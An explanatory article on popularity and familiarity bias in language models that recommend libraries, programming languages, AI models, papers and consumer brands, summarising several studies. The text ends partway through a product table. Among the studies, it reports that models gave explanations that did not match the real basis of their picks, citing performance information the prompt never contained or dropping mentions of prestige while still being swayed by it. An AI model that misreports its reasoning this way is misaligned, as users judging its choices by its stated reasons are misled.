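# Familiarity and popularity bias in language model recommendations

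## What it means for a language model to favour a familiar option

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often recommend things such as software libraries, cloud services and papers. A model has popularity bias if it chooses better-known options more often than their suitability for the task warrants. Picking a well-known option does not by itself show bias, because such options are often good and may be the right choice.

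Suppose a developer asks an assistant to recommend a Python web framework (a ready-made body of code for building websites) without mentioning the site's size, its traffic or whether it needs a database. Django, Flask and FastAPI are all well known, and dozens of smaller frameworks exist. If the assistant answers Django, the preference was already in the model, because nothing in the request favours Django over Flask. This is a name-only choice, meaning one based on names or a category and no requirements. If the developer had also left out the word "Python", the assistant would probably have defaulted to Python in a similar way. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), models wrote Python for at least 93.5% of the tasks in every benchmark but one.

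### From a prompt to a pick

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 44% and "the" 33%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Answering a question works the same way, because answers are likely continuations of questions.

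The name of a framework may take several tokens, so its probability is the product of those tokens' probabilities. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compute the probability of each outcome this way in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, then rescale the probabilities of the outcomes under study to add up to one. If "Django" gets 36% and "Flask" 4%, with the rest going to other names and to openings like "It depends", rescaling over those two names gives 90% and 10%, or odds of 9 to 1.

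Repeated runs reproduce a model's probabilities only if the software samples from them unchanged. Many set-ups first make the likely tokens even likelier. At the extreme setting, the software always picks the most likely token, so a model that favours Django 55 to 45 will answer Django every time. Results can therefore show a near-total preference when the model has only a slight one.

The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and after each error the network is adjusted to make the correct word more likely. A framework that appears in many tutorials becomes more probable at this stage. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer requests. In preference training, the model sees two responses to the same request, one of which a person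 or another model has marked as better, and learns to produce the better one. The last stage rewards correct answers to problems that have them, such as mathematics problems.

A short derivation shows what preference training can do to a lean that already exists. Many versions of it look for the probabilities P that maximise a reward minus a penalty for straying from the earlier model:

Σ P(y)·R(y) − β·Σ P(y)·log[P(y)/P₀(y)]

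Here y runs over the possible answers, R is the reward, P₀ is the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this by setting the derivative for each answer to zero while the probabilities sum to one. The result is that log P(y) equals log P₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant. For two answers A and B the constant cancels, which leaves:

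odds after training = odds before training × exp[(R(A) − R(B))/β]

If the judges score "Django" and "Flask" as equally good answers, the exponential equals one and the odds stay at 9 to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out this consequence in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With β at 0.05, however, even a reward gap of 0.1 in Flask's favour multiplies its odds by about 7.4 and reduces Django's lead to roughly 1.2 to 1. The formula describes the optimum of training, which real runs may not reach. Still, it fits Parikh's (2026) observation in *How Language Models Learn Taste* that, in three openly documented training sequences, pretraining supplied the candidate brands and preference training shifted the model's choice among them.

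### Popularity, exposure, familiarity and quality

Popularity is how widely people know or use an option. Researchers measure it by counting page views, downloads, citations, or stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Exposure is how often the option appears in the text a model trained on. The two usually rise together, but not always. Certifi, a small package of security certificates, is installed automatically with many other Python packages, so it has a huge number of downloads although few people write about it. A framework released last month may have thousands of users but no exposure in a model whose training text ends a year earlier.

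Familiarity is how well a model knows an option as a result of exposure. Few outsiders can measure exposure directly, since the companies behind the leading models do not publish their training text, so they often test familiarity instead. Results can differ considerably depending on the test. *Brand Recall and Category Accuracy in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 business software brands. The model named 510 of them when completing sentences about software categories, but it ranked the right category first for 787 when given five candidate categories for each brand. At least 277 of those 787 must be brands it had not named, whereas blind guessing would get only about 98 of the 490 unnamed brands right. A brand's absence from a model's suggestions is therefore weak evidence that the model does not know it.

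Exposure also does not determine which familiar option a model favours. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree". Models tended to give words that are common in general text more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the top answer was the most common candidate word in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers and "potato" only 4 of 828. If models drew their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer's share would have averaged 12%, but Parikh observed 63%.

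General word frequency is a rough measure of exposure, so this result probably understates the effect of exposure. A model learns how often "carrot" follows talk of vegetables, which a count of the word alone does not capture. The result does rule out the simplest explanation, that a model repeats whichever name appeared most often in its training data.

Quality, or fitness, is how well an option does the job at hand, and it is the hardest of the four to separate from the others. People adopt good software and write about it, and that writing becomes training text. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) profiled the third-party libraries that models recommended in answer to programming questions. The typical library had 6,962 stars and 1,140 other projects depending on it, was more than seven years old, and was well maintained. A model could have produced these recommendations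 by choosing purely on fame or purely on quality. To tell which, an experimenter has to vary fame and quality independently, for instance by swapping the names on two product descriptions or giving the obscure product better specifications.

### Prior odds and task information

A simple piece of arithmetic keeps the pull of a name separate from the pull of the facts. Write the odds of picking A over B as a product:

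odds of A over B = prior odds × odds from task information

The prior odds are the model's odds of choosing each option when the prompt contains only the options' names. Familiarity is the main suspected cause of these odds, though in a finished model they also reflect any effects of preference training. Task information is anything supplied with the request that is relevant to the choice, such as requirements, documents or existing code.

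Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 for Django, and the developer adds a detail that favours FastAPI by 3 to 1. The odds become 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1, so the model still recommends Django 75% of the time. Django's share has fallen from 90%, but anyone who looked only at the most common answer would see no change. A second independent detail of equal weight makes the odds even. A third such detail makes them 9 × 1/27, or 1 to 3, so the model recommends FastAPI 75% of the time.

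| Odds from task information, in favour of B | Resulting odds, A to B | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (1 to 1) | 9 to 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 27 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 75% |

A strong prior is not necessarily a bias. If Django suited nine times as many of developers' projects as the alternative, odds of 9 to 1 would be a sensible starting point. A model can choose wrongly for two different reasons. Its prior may be too strong, or it may respond too weakly to what the developer wrote, treating a detail that should change the odds by a factor of 27 as if it changed them by a factor of 3. Both errors look like a preference for the well-known option, so an experimenter has to compare the model's choices with and without the developer's details to distinguish them.

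The coin-flip study by Gupta and colleagues shows the effect of both terms when the right answer is known. Every model tested initially favoured heads. Telling base models (those fresh from pretraining) that a coin was unfair had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Example flips changed their answers much more. Three examples helped, although a hundred did not bring the models all the way to the true rate. Most of the remaining error came from the initial preference for heads rather than from faulty updating.

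Describing a model's choices with odds does not imply that the model contains a stored prior and multiplies it by anything. Gupta and colleagues claim only that language models' predictions can behave in a Bayesian way, not that the models are explicitly Bayesian. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar equation to models' behaviour, with a starting log-odds and evidence that builds up at a diminishing rate, to investigate whether the pattern reflects inference or the copying of recent tokens. The odds are a useful description of the choices in either case.

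### Measuring bias among equivalent options

When several options would do the stated task equally well, the task information favours none of them. The second term in the product is then 1 to 1, so any remaining preference comes from the prior or from how the prompt presents the list. A bias is therefore easiest to isolate when the options are equivalent.

The usual measure is the total variation distance from equal shares, which Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, apply to models choosing among software tools. With K options, where option i receives a share pᵢ of the picks, the distance is:

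d = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

Suppose a model chooses among five interchangeable weather services 100 times and picks them 70, 15, 10, 5 and 0 times. Equal shares would be 20 picks each, so the gaps are 50, 5, 10, 15 and 20, which add up to 100 picks, or 1.0 as a share of the total. This sum counts each excess pick twice, once as a surplus for one service and once as a shortfall for another, so halving it gives a distance of 0.5. This means that half of all the picks would have to move to make the shares equal.

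The distance has a maximum of 1 − 1/K for a list of K options, which is 0.8 for five options and 0.5 for two, so distances from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable. Chance also tends to push it above zero. A model making 100 picks uniformly at random among five options would score about 0.08 on average. The distance also does not show which options were favoured. It would still be 0.5 if the 70 picks had gone to the most obscure service, so to show popularity bias, a researcher also has to show that the extra picks went to the better-known names.

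### Why the list has to rotate

Models also respond to an option's position in a list and to the letter that labels it. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) put all the correct answers in a multiple-choice test under the same letter. LLaMA-30B, an open model of the time, scored 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Much of the effect came from the letters. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, removing them cut the spread between answer positions from 5.5 points to 1.0, while shuffling the letters among the positions had little effect. Zheng and colleagues describe the observed choice as a prior for the label multiplied by a belief about the content, which is the same odds picture with a different source for the prior.

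Newer models do better on tests of this kind. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on English questions. When the models answered directly, the largest gap in accuracy between positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Prompting DeepSeek-V4 to reason step by step reduced its gap to 1.5 points, and models that reason at length before answering showed almost no gap.

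Those questions have right answers, though, which makes order effects hard to see. Suppose that coming first doubles an option's odds of being chosen. If the content favours an answer by 99 to 1, its share moves only between about 98.0% and 99.5% as the order changes, which few people would notice. If two options are equivalent, the same doubling moves an option's share between 33% and 67%. Recent models still show order effects in close judgements, but the evidence is mixed. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare a research design with a copy containing a planted flaw. They often chose the sound design in one order but not in the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 was among the most visibly affected. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), however, most models chose almost evenly across positions when titles came in random order, and they favoured early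 positions less than people did.

Nobody can tell in advance how strongly the order of options will matter, so it is safest to vary it. If a famous service is always listed first, a preference for the first position can't be distinguished from a preference for fame. Cyclic rotation shows a list of K options K times, moving the top item to the bottom each time, so that every option occupies every position once. Five options take five runs, compared with 120 for every possible order. However, an option still comes before the one that originally followed it in four of the five lists, which random shuffles avoid. Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of orders worked about as well as rotation, provided each option was paired with each label once.

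Averaging over the orders removes most of the effect of position. If the true preference for A is 9 to 1 and being listed first doubles an option's odds, A gets 94.7% when it comes first and 81.8% when it comes second. The average of 88.3% is close to the 90% that the preference alone would give. Averaging matters more as lists grow. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, tested lists of up to 160 candidates and found that picks shifted towards the early entries. Combining the answers from several shuffled orders raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 20 points on the longest lists.

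### When equal shares are a fair standard

Equal shares are a sensible yardstick only when the options are equivalent. Five weather services may all return a forecast for Paris while one of them fails on a tenth of its calls. A model that avoids that service serves its users better, even though its choices are further from equal shares. Equivalence also depends on the task. Two services may be interchangeable for today's temperature but differ greatly in quality for a ten-day marine forecast. When the services are interchangeable, the user loses nothing whichever one the model picks, so a large distance from equal shares shows that choices are concentrated, not that any answer was bad.

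Web frameworks clearly fail the condition. Django comes with a database layer and an administration site, while Flask leaves both to add-ons. For a team that needs both within days, a model that recommends Django 100 times out of 100 may be right every time, yet with five frameworks on the list it would score 0.8, the worst possible result. The case of the developer who gave no requirements is harder to judge. The frameworks differ, so there is no particular reason to treat equal shares as fair, but the request gives no basis for ranking them. A fair pick then depends on the kinds of project such developers usually work on.

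## The view that models put familiarity ahead of fitness

When a developer gives no requirements, there may be no better choice than the familiar one. The preference for familiar tools looks more like a fault when the request states a requirement, such as speed, and the model still chooses the familiar option. On this view, models put familiarity ahead of the needs of the task, and users get worse tools than the model could have offered. Most studies so far give stronger evidence that models pick the better-known option than that another option would have served the user better.

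The fullest evidence comes from *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, which Lukas Twist and colleagues published in July 2026. They tested eight models: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and four models with downloadable weights (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM). They sent each request in a fresh session, with default settings and no background instructions.

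### Established libraries and newer rivals

For their first experiment, Twist and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python programming tasks with reference solutions. They kept the 525 tasks whose reference solution uses an external library (one that does not come with Python) and whose description does not name it. The prompt gave the task and added, "Choose, import and use at least one external library." Each model answered every task three times. The models also wrote the initial code for five Python projects, 100 times each: a database, a neural network, a distributed computing system, a web scraper and a web server.

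On the benchmark tasks, all eight models mainly used the same three libraries: NumPy for numerical arrays, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. Twist and colleagues then looked for libraries with similar uses that were gaining GitHub stars faster, and checked how often the models used them.

| Job | Most-used library | Rival gaining stars faster |
|---|---|---|
| Computation tasks | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, never |
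| Charts | Matplotlib, 57% of tasks | Plotly, one task |
| Web server project | Flask, 88% of responses | FastAPI, 9% of responses |
| Distributed computing project | Dask, 52% of responses | Ray, 16% of responses |

Polars does much the same job as pandas and was gaining stars twice as fast, yet no model used it once.

Each model had a strong default, but the averages don't show how much these defaults varied between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its web servers and Flask in 39%, while five of the other models never used FastAPI. Qwen-2.5-Coder always chose Ray for distributed computing. For the neural network, Sonnet always used PyTorch, while Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek always used TensorFlow.

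The popularity explanation also fits distributed computing poorly. A third library, Celery, came out in 2009, six years before Dask, and had more stars, but the models used it in 0.4% of responses. If they simply favoured old and well-known libraries, they should have used Celery much more often. Dask may appear more often in the data science code that the models learned from, but the experiment does not test this.

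Twist and colleagues also consider the range of libraries narrow. Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries over the 525 tasks, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But the reference solutions to the same tasks use only 34, so the range reflects the benchmark at least as much as the models.

### What the NumPy figures count

The study's best-known figure is that models used NumPy needlessly in "up to 45%" of cases. That figure is a share of the tasks where Claude 3.5 Sonnet used NumPy. Of the 525 reference solutions, 220 use NumPy and 305 do not. Sonnet imported NumPy for 188 of the 220 tasks and 152 of the 305, or 340 in all, and 152 is 45% of 340. The equivalent figure for Qwen-2.5-Coder, the lowest of the eight models, was 35%. Sonnet's 152 tasks are 29% of all 525.

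In the same study, NumPy also appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use it. Counts for individual models ranged from 76 for DeepSeek-LLM to 165 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The figure of 192 must therefore pool all eight models, counting a task if any model used NumPy in any of its three attempts, which gives each task 24 chances to count.

Even the counts for single models compare three attempts at each task with one reference solution, which inflates the apparent overuse of NumPy. DeepSeek-LLM still used NumPy for only 206 tasks, fewer than the 220 in the reference solutions. Sonnet and Haiku clearly used it much more, for 340 and 371 tasks.

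Most programming tasks have several good solutions, so departing from the reference solution is not necessarily a mistake. One benchmark task is to produce lists of random integers and the mean of each list. Python can compute a mean without an external library, but the prompt required one, so NumPy is an obvious choice.

To check whether that instruction had caused the pattern, Twist and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with three other prompts. When the prompt made the external library optional or didn't mention it, the use of common libraries stayed about the same or rose. Only an instruction to use Python's standard library unless an external one was strictly necessary made a clear difference, and the external libraries that remained came from the same familiar set. So the wording affected how often these two models imported libraries, but had little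 effect on which ones they chose. Importing NumPy to compute a mean is still a small fault, since it adds an unnecessary dependency.

### Python where speed matters

The second experiment gives the view better support, because the requests stated requirements that favour other options. Twist and colleagues asked for the initial code of five projects without naming a language:

- a high-performance web server for many simultaneous requests
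- a cross-platform application with a graphical interface
- a low-latency trading platform
- a high-performance library for running tasks in parallel
- a command-line application for system-level programming

They consider Python a poor choice for all five. It usually runs more slowly than compiled languages such as C++ and Rust, and its standard version lets only one thread execute Python code at a time.

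The study collected 100 responses for each of the 40 combinations of eight models and five projects. Python was the most-used language in 23 combinations, hence the study's 58% figure, and JavaScript was in eight. No model wrote Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety, in any of the 4,000 responses. On the trading platform, seven of the eight models used Python most often, and five of them used it every time. The exception, Sonnet, used Java in 63% of its responses and C++ in 30%.

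Sampling settings do not fully explain these near-total preferences. At its default setting, which samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in Python 100 times out of 100. Changing the setting had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's choices and almost none on Qwen-2.5-Coder's.

The evidence that Python was the wrong choice is less direct. Twist and colleagues relied on the general properties of the languages and did not run the programs to compare their speed. A request for "initial code" could also mean a prototype, for which Python is often a reasonable choice. This defence is stronger for the graphical application than for the trading platform, where the first line of the request mentioned low latency and a later rewrite would take a lot of work.

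### Recommending one language and writing another

The third experiment makes it unlikely that models write Python because they do not know that other languages suit the job better. Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages for the same five projects. They did this three times per project, averaged the ranks and compared the result with the languages the model had used.

The top recommendation matched the most-used language in only 7 of the 40 combinations. For the trading platform, seven models ranked C++ first and Llama ranked Rust first, yet no model used its own first choice most often. For the web server, GPT-4o-mini's average ranking put Go first, Rust second, JavaScript third and Python eighth. Its code was in JavaScript 73% of the time, Python 28% and Go 2%. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because one response may use several languages.)

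For libraries, the gap between what models recommend and what they use is smaller than the study's main measure suggests. Twist and colleagues compared the full rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Only 9 of the 40 correlations for libraries were statistically significant, but the test is not very informative when a model uses just one or two of the libraries it listed. In the database project, all eight models recommended the library SQLAlchemy first and used it in at least 99% of responses, yet none of the eight correlations was significant. In the web server project, seven of the eight models used their first recommendation more than any other framework. The finding that models don't use what they recommend is therefore much stronger for programming languages than for libraries.

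In an appendix, Twist and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt closes the gap. They repeated the five language projects with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder, adding one of three instructions: think step by step about which language to use, double-check the choice before writing code, or first list the best languages and then use the list. The results for the trading platform were typical of the larger changes.

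| Added instruction | GPT-4o-mini: C++ | GPT-4o-mini: Python | Qwen: C++ | Qwen: Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| think step by step | 88% | 9% | 89% | 27% |
| double-check | 66% | 7% | 35% | 6% |
| list first | 100% | 0% | 96% | 10% |

With the instructions, the language a model ranked first was also the one it used most in 23 of 30 cases, which covered two models, five projects and three instructions. Without the instructions, this was true in 3 of 10 cases. Python was the most used language in 5 of those 10 cases, but in none of the 30. For the parallel-processing library, GPT-4o-mini's use of Rust rose from zero to more than half of its responses. Some mismatches remained. For example, Qwen ranked C# first for the graphical application but kept using Dart.

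The added instructions contained no new facts about the projects. The original prompt already included the need for low latency, and the models already ranked C++ above Python when asked. In terms of the odds described earlier, a weak response to the task information seems to explain this better than an overwhelming prior does. The models apparently did not compare languages unless something in the prompt made them. Alternatively, the instructions may have acted as a hint, since a user who asks for a careful choice of language probably cares about the language. Either way, users who made the plain request got Python from models that could have given them C++.

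There is also evidence that the default can be changed from inside the model. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) studied three open code models that default to particular languages and libraries when the prompt names none. Adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations made it use the language or library they had selected much more often. This often had an effect even when the prompt asked for the opposite choice.

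More recent models also show gaps between the code they prefer in descriptions and the code they choose, at least in matters of style. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, pairs of working solutions to Python problems. Each model chose first between short descriptions of style, such as minimal or extensive commenting, and then between the two solutions. Many models preferred one style when it was described and the other in the code itself. Llama-3-8B's two choices agreed only 35% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random picking. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its agreement to 67%.

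High agreement in that test could also be misleading. Qwen3-8B's choices agreed 90% of the time, but when Mokhova and colleagues swapped the order of the options, it never stayed with the same option, because it was choosing by position in the list. The study concerns how a model judges finished code, so it supports the general finding that stated preferences are unreliable but not the specific finding about languages.

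### Stars as a measure of merit

The comparisons between libraries have a weakness that the language projects do not share. Faster growth in GitHub stars shows that Polars was becoming popular, but not that it would have done any of the 525 tasks better than pandas. The reference solutions use pandas for 232 of those tasks. The four comparisons show that models favoured long-popular options over recently popular ones. This may be a fault if the newer library is better, but it may also be sensible, since standard tools have benefits too.

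The models are also old, with training cut-offs between September 2021 and July 2024. The cut-off date seems to have affected the web server results. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the earliest cut-off, used Flask every time, while Sonnet, with one of the latest, used FastAPI more often. But Haiku had the same cut-off as Sonnet and used Flask three times as often as FastAPI, so the date cannot be the whole explanation.

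Whether current models behave the same way is less certain. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites later work by Gu and colleagues in which models again used widely adopted libraries and overlooked less popular ones that do the same job. But Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that coding agents working in real repositories use a wider variety of libraries.

### Choosing AI models by their likes

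Some AI systems use a language model as an orchestrator, which splits a request into tasks and chooses a specialised model for each. *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) examined this choice in one such system, JARVIS, where GPT-4o-mini, the orchestrator, chose among 26 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and users can "like" them. Smirnova and colleagues measured fitness directly by running the candidates and recording the accuracy and energy use of each.

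For image captions, GPT-4o-mini picked ViT-GPT2 for every request. ViT-GPT2 had an accuracy score of 0.284 and used 12.7 joules per request. Another candidate, BLIP-Capt-B, was more accurate, at 0.315, and used slightly less energy, at 12.5 joules. It had only 44 likes, and GPT-4o-mini never picked it. For questions about images, GPT-4o-mini always picked a model that scored 0.414, although another scored 0.531 and used about 6% more energy.

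These results do not show that familiarity was responsible. The descriptions in GPT-4o-mini's prompt included the number of likes, a measure of popularity. Smirnova and colleagues also say that the default method in JARVIS prioritises the most-liked models, so GPT-4o-mini may have been following the system's design.

They therefore repeated the experiment without likes or downloads, and the picks stayed just as concentrated. For example, GPT-4o-mini chose one object-detection model more than 99% of the time. The reason it gave was that this model performed better than a related one, but the description did not include that information. The table compares the accuracy of the picks with that of Smirnova and colleagues' selection method, which uses measured accuracy and energy.

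| Task | Likes shown | Likes removed | Best result from measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 28.6% | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| Questions about images | 40.6% | 40.6% | 52.5% |
| Object detection | 65.0% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

In object detection, removing the likes brought GPT-4o-mini close to the best result, so its own knowledge of the models was enough to choose well and the likes had made its choices worse. In the other two tasks, it did equally badly with and without them. Smirnova and colleagues conclude that choices based on popularity or on a model's own knowledge are consistently worse than they could be, but their detection result without likes is an exception. The study is still the clearest technical case of a user losing accuracy because the orchestrator chose models by reputation.

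### Highly cited papers

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models produced 69,557 references, of which 40,529 matched a real publication. The matched references had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the median for papers in each field was between 50 and 100.

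Part of this gap comes from Naser's prompts, which asked for work that was either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational", and influential papers usually have many citations. The count also leaves out references that matched nothing. Models invented references more often in fields that probably take up less of their training text, with rates of 50% in structural engineering and 27% in AI. If the same holds for obscure papers within a field, leaving out the unmatched references makes the models' recommendations appear more skewed toward famous papers than they were.

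Newer models did not consistently cite less famous work. From GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, the median citation count rose from 743 to 1,036, while the share of unmatched references fell from 45% to 11%. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, the median fell from 743 to 362, but the unmatched share rose from 49% to 57%.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences in 2025 and hid the sentences that contained citations. They gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the sentences before and after each gap, along with the paper's title and section heading. They asked each model to fill the gap with as many real papers as the hidden sentence had cited, but did not ask for influential work. They could then compare each model's choices with the human ones.

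The models mostly cited papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers that human authors cited for the same purpose. The difference was largest when the citation supported a claim, and much smaller when the sentence contrasted the cited work with the author's own or disagreed with it. In those sentences, two models chose papers with slightly fewer citations than the ones people chose. A model that simply preferred famous papers would presumably prefer them for every kind of citation.

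Human choices are not a perfect standard of fitness either. Where Liu and colleagues could trace the connection, 7 to 10% of human citations went to the authors' own papers or those of direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% for the models. Some of these citations may reflect acquaintance more than merit, but are probably too few to explain a fourfold difference. Data are also missing because between 18% and 60% of the models' references did not match any record.

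In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 papers in each of four fields of AI. They rejected the hypothesis that models tend to recommend papers with higher citation counts, because the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on a list of 50 important papers in each field.

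However, Tian and colleagues had compiled that list partly by sorting papers by citations, so a model could strongly favour famous papers and still recommend ones less cited on average than those on the list. Only 15% of ChatGPT's recommendations and 20% of Claude's counted as correct. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models prefer highly cited work to less cited work. The studies are therefore compatible. Models cite papers that are much better known than a typical paper, and usually better known than those a human author would cite, but less famous on average than the most cited papers in a field.

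Unlike these comparisons, the experiment in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) separated a paper's fame from its content. The researchers gave eight models 250 research questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked them to pick the paper that best addressed each question. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, citation count, and journal or conference, along with its authors' institutions and h-indices (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). The researchers then swapped the prestige information between high-ranking and low-ranking papers, keeping the titles, abstracts and list order the same.

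The models changed their pick in 2,328 of 5,940 comparisons, or 39%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models sampled their answers and could have picked differently on a rerun. But chance would not explain why the changes tended to favour the paper with the more prestigious details. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the effect is not confined to the older models in the library study. However, it concerns prestige shown in the prompt, not familiarity from training.

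The journal or conference and the authors' h-indexes influenced the models more than citation counts did. In a pilot with three small open models, Jinadu and colleagues estimated weights of 35% for the journal or conference, 29% for the authors' median h-index, 19% for the highest h-index, 14% for the citation count and 3% for the institution. A good journal may be some evidence that a paper is reliable, but the models were asked about relevance to the question and had the abstracts to judge it by.

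Jinadu and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore prestige. A mild version reduced the number of changed picks for most of the open models but increased it for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Across the experiment, such instructions removed mentions of prestige from the models' explanations much faster than they removed its effect on the picks. A user who judged the bias by the explanations would therefore underestimate it.

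## The view that a known name only settles ties

A milder view is that a familiar name decides the model's choice only when the model sees no other difference between the options, and so has the most influence when the user would lose little by either choice. The main support comes from *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), which reports experiments on skincare products. The researchers set every product's specifications themselves and could change them one at a time.

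### One real brand and nine invented ones

Chu and Hou chose CeraVe as the well-known brand for moisturisers and cleansers, Paula's Choice for exfoliants and EltaMD for sunscreens. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate names for rival brands, such as PureGlow Essence, and dropped any name that had more than 100 Google results or that the tested models seemed to have information about.

Each list contained one real brand and nine invented ones, all with the same active ingredients, price, rating (4.5 stars) and number of reviews (5,000). The prompt described a 25-year-old programmer with oily, acne-prone skin and asked for one recommendation. Chu and Hou tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in English and Chinese.

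The real brand won all 670 valid trials, while an equal split would have given it 67. If the trials were independent, a brand with a 99% chance of winning each trial would have about a 0.1% chance of winning them all.

They then set one real brand against one invented brand and gave each either good or bad specifications.

| Real brand's specifications | Invented brand's specifications | Real brand chosen |
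|---|---|---|
| good | good | 96.6% |
| bad | bad | 96.7% |
| good | bad | 95.8% |
| bad | good | 3.0% |

Fame hardly ever overrode a clear difference between brands in this experiment. When the invented brand was better, the real one won between 1.7% and 4.6% of the time, depending on the category. Even those wins may not be due to its name, because the real brand also lost about 4% of the time when it was both better and better known. A few percent of the answers therefore probably reflect something else, such as the order of the options.

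### How small a difference is enough

To find the tipping point, Chu and Hou varied the size of the invented brand's advantage, changing one attribute at a time. Their figures imply that the smallest advantages were about 0.1 stars, a 10% discount and twice as many reviews.

| Invented brand's advantage | None | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 6.0% | 64.3% | 75.1% |
| Lower price | 3.6% | 66.8% | 81.5% |
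| More reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Better ingredients | 4.2% | 77.3% | 76.6% |

Most of the change came at the first step, as one would expect if the name only breaks ties. Chu and Hou estimate that a lead of 0.075 stars would split the choices evenly. They did not test that lead, but interpolated it along a straight line between 6.0% at no lead and 64.3% at the smallest lead tested. If the models switch as soon as they see any difference, a much smaller lead could be enough.

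The estimate also averages over models that behaved very differently. At the smallest rating lead, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. In English alone, Claude's figure was 11%. Larger leads raised it to only 42.5%, so no rating lead in the experiment produced an even split for Claude. The tie-breaker account therefore fits two of the three models well and Claude rather poorly, at least for ratings.

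Claude's reluctance may partly come from giving little weight to small rating differences, rather than from favoring the brand. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models eight listings that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of the other seven 28.7% of the time, GPT-4o did so 71.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. When models passed over the best listing in tests of this kind, some said they had chosen the "standard" rating or price, or attributed the difference to a display error. Claude Sonnet 4 still chose the better listing in most trials, so overlooking a 0.1-star difference probably explains only part of the newer Claude model's result.

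### Cables and batteries

Skincare is hard to judge before buying, which might make a brand's reputation unusually important. Chu and Hou therefore repeated the experiments with USB-C cables and AA batteries, using Anker and Duracell as the real brands. When the specifications were identical, the real brand again won every valid trial.

| Smallest advantage | Skincare | Cables (Anker) | Batteries (Duracell) |
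|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 64.3% | 43.4% | 67.3% |
| Lower price | 66.8% | 46.8% | 83.9% |
| More reviews | 79.7% | 75.7% | 78.2% |

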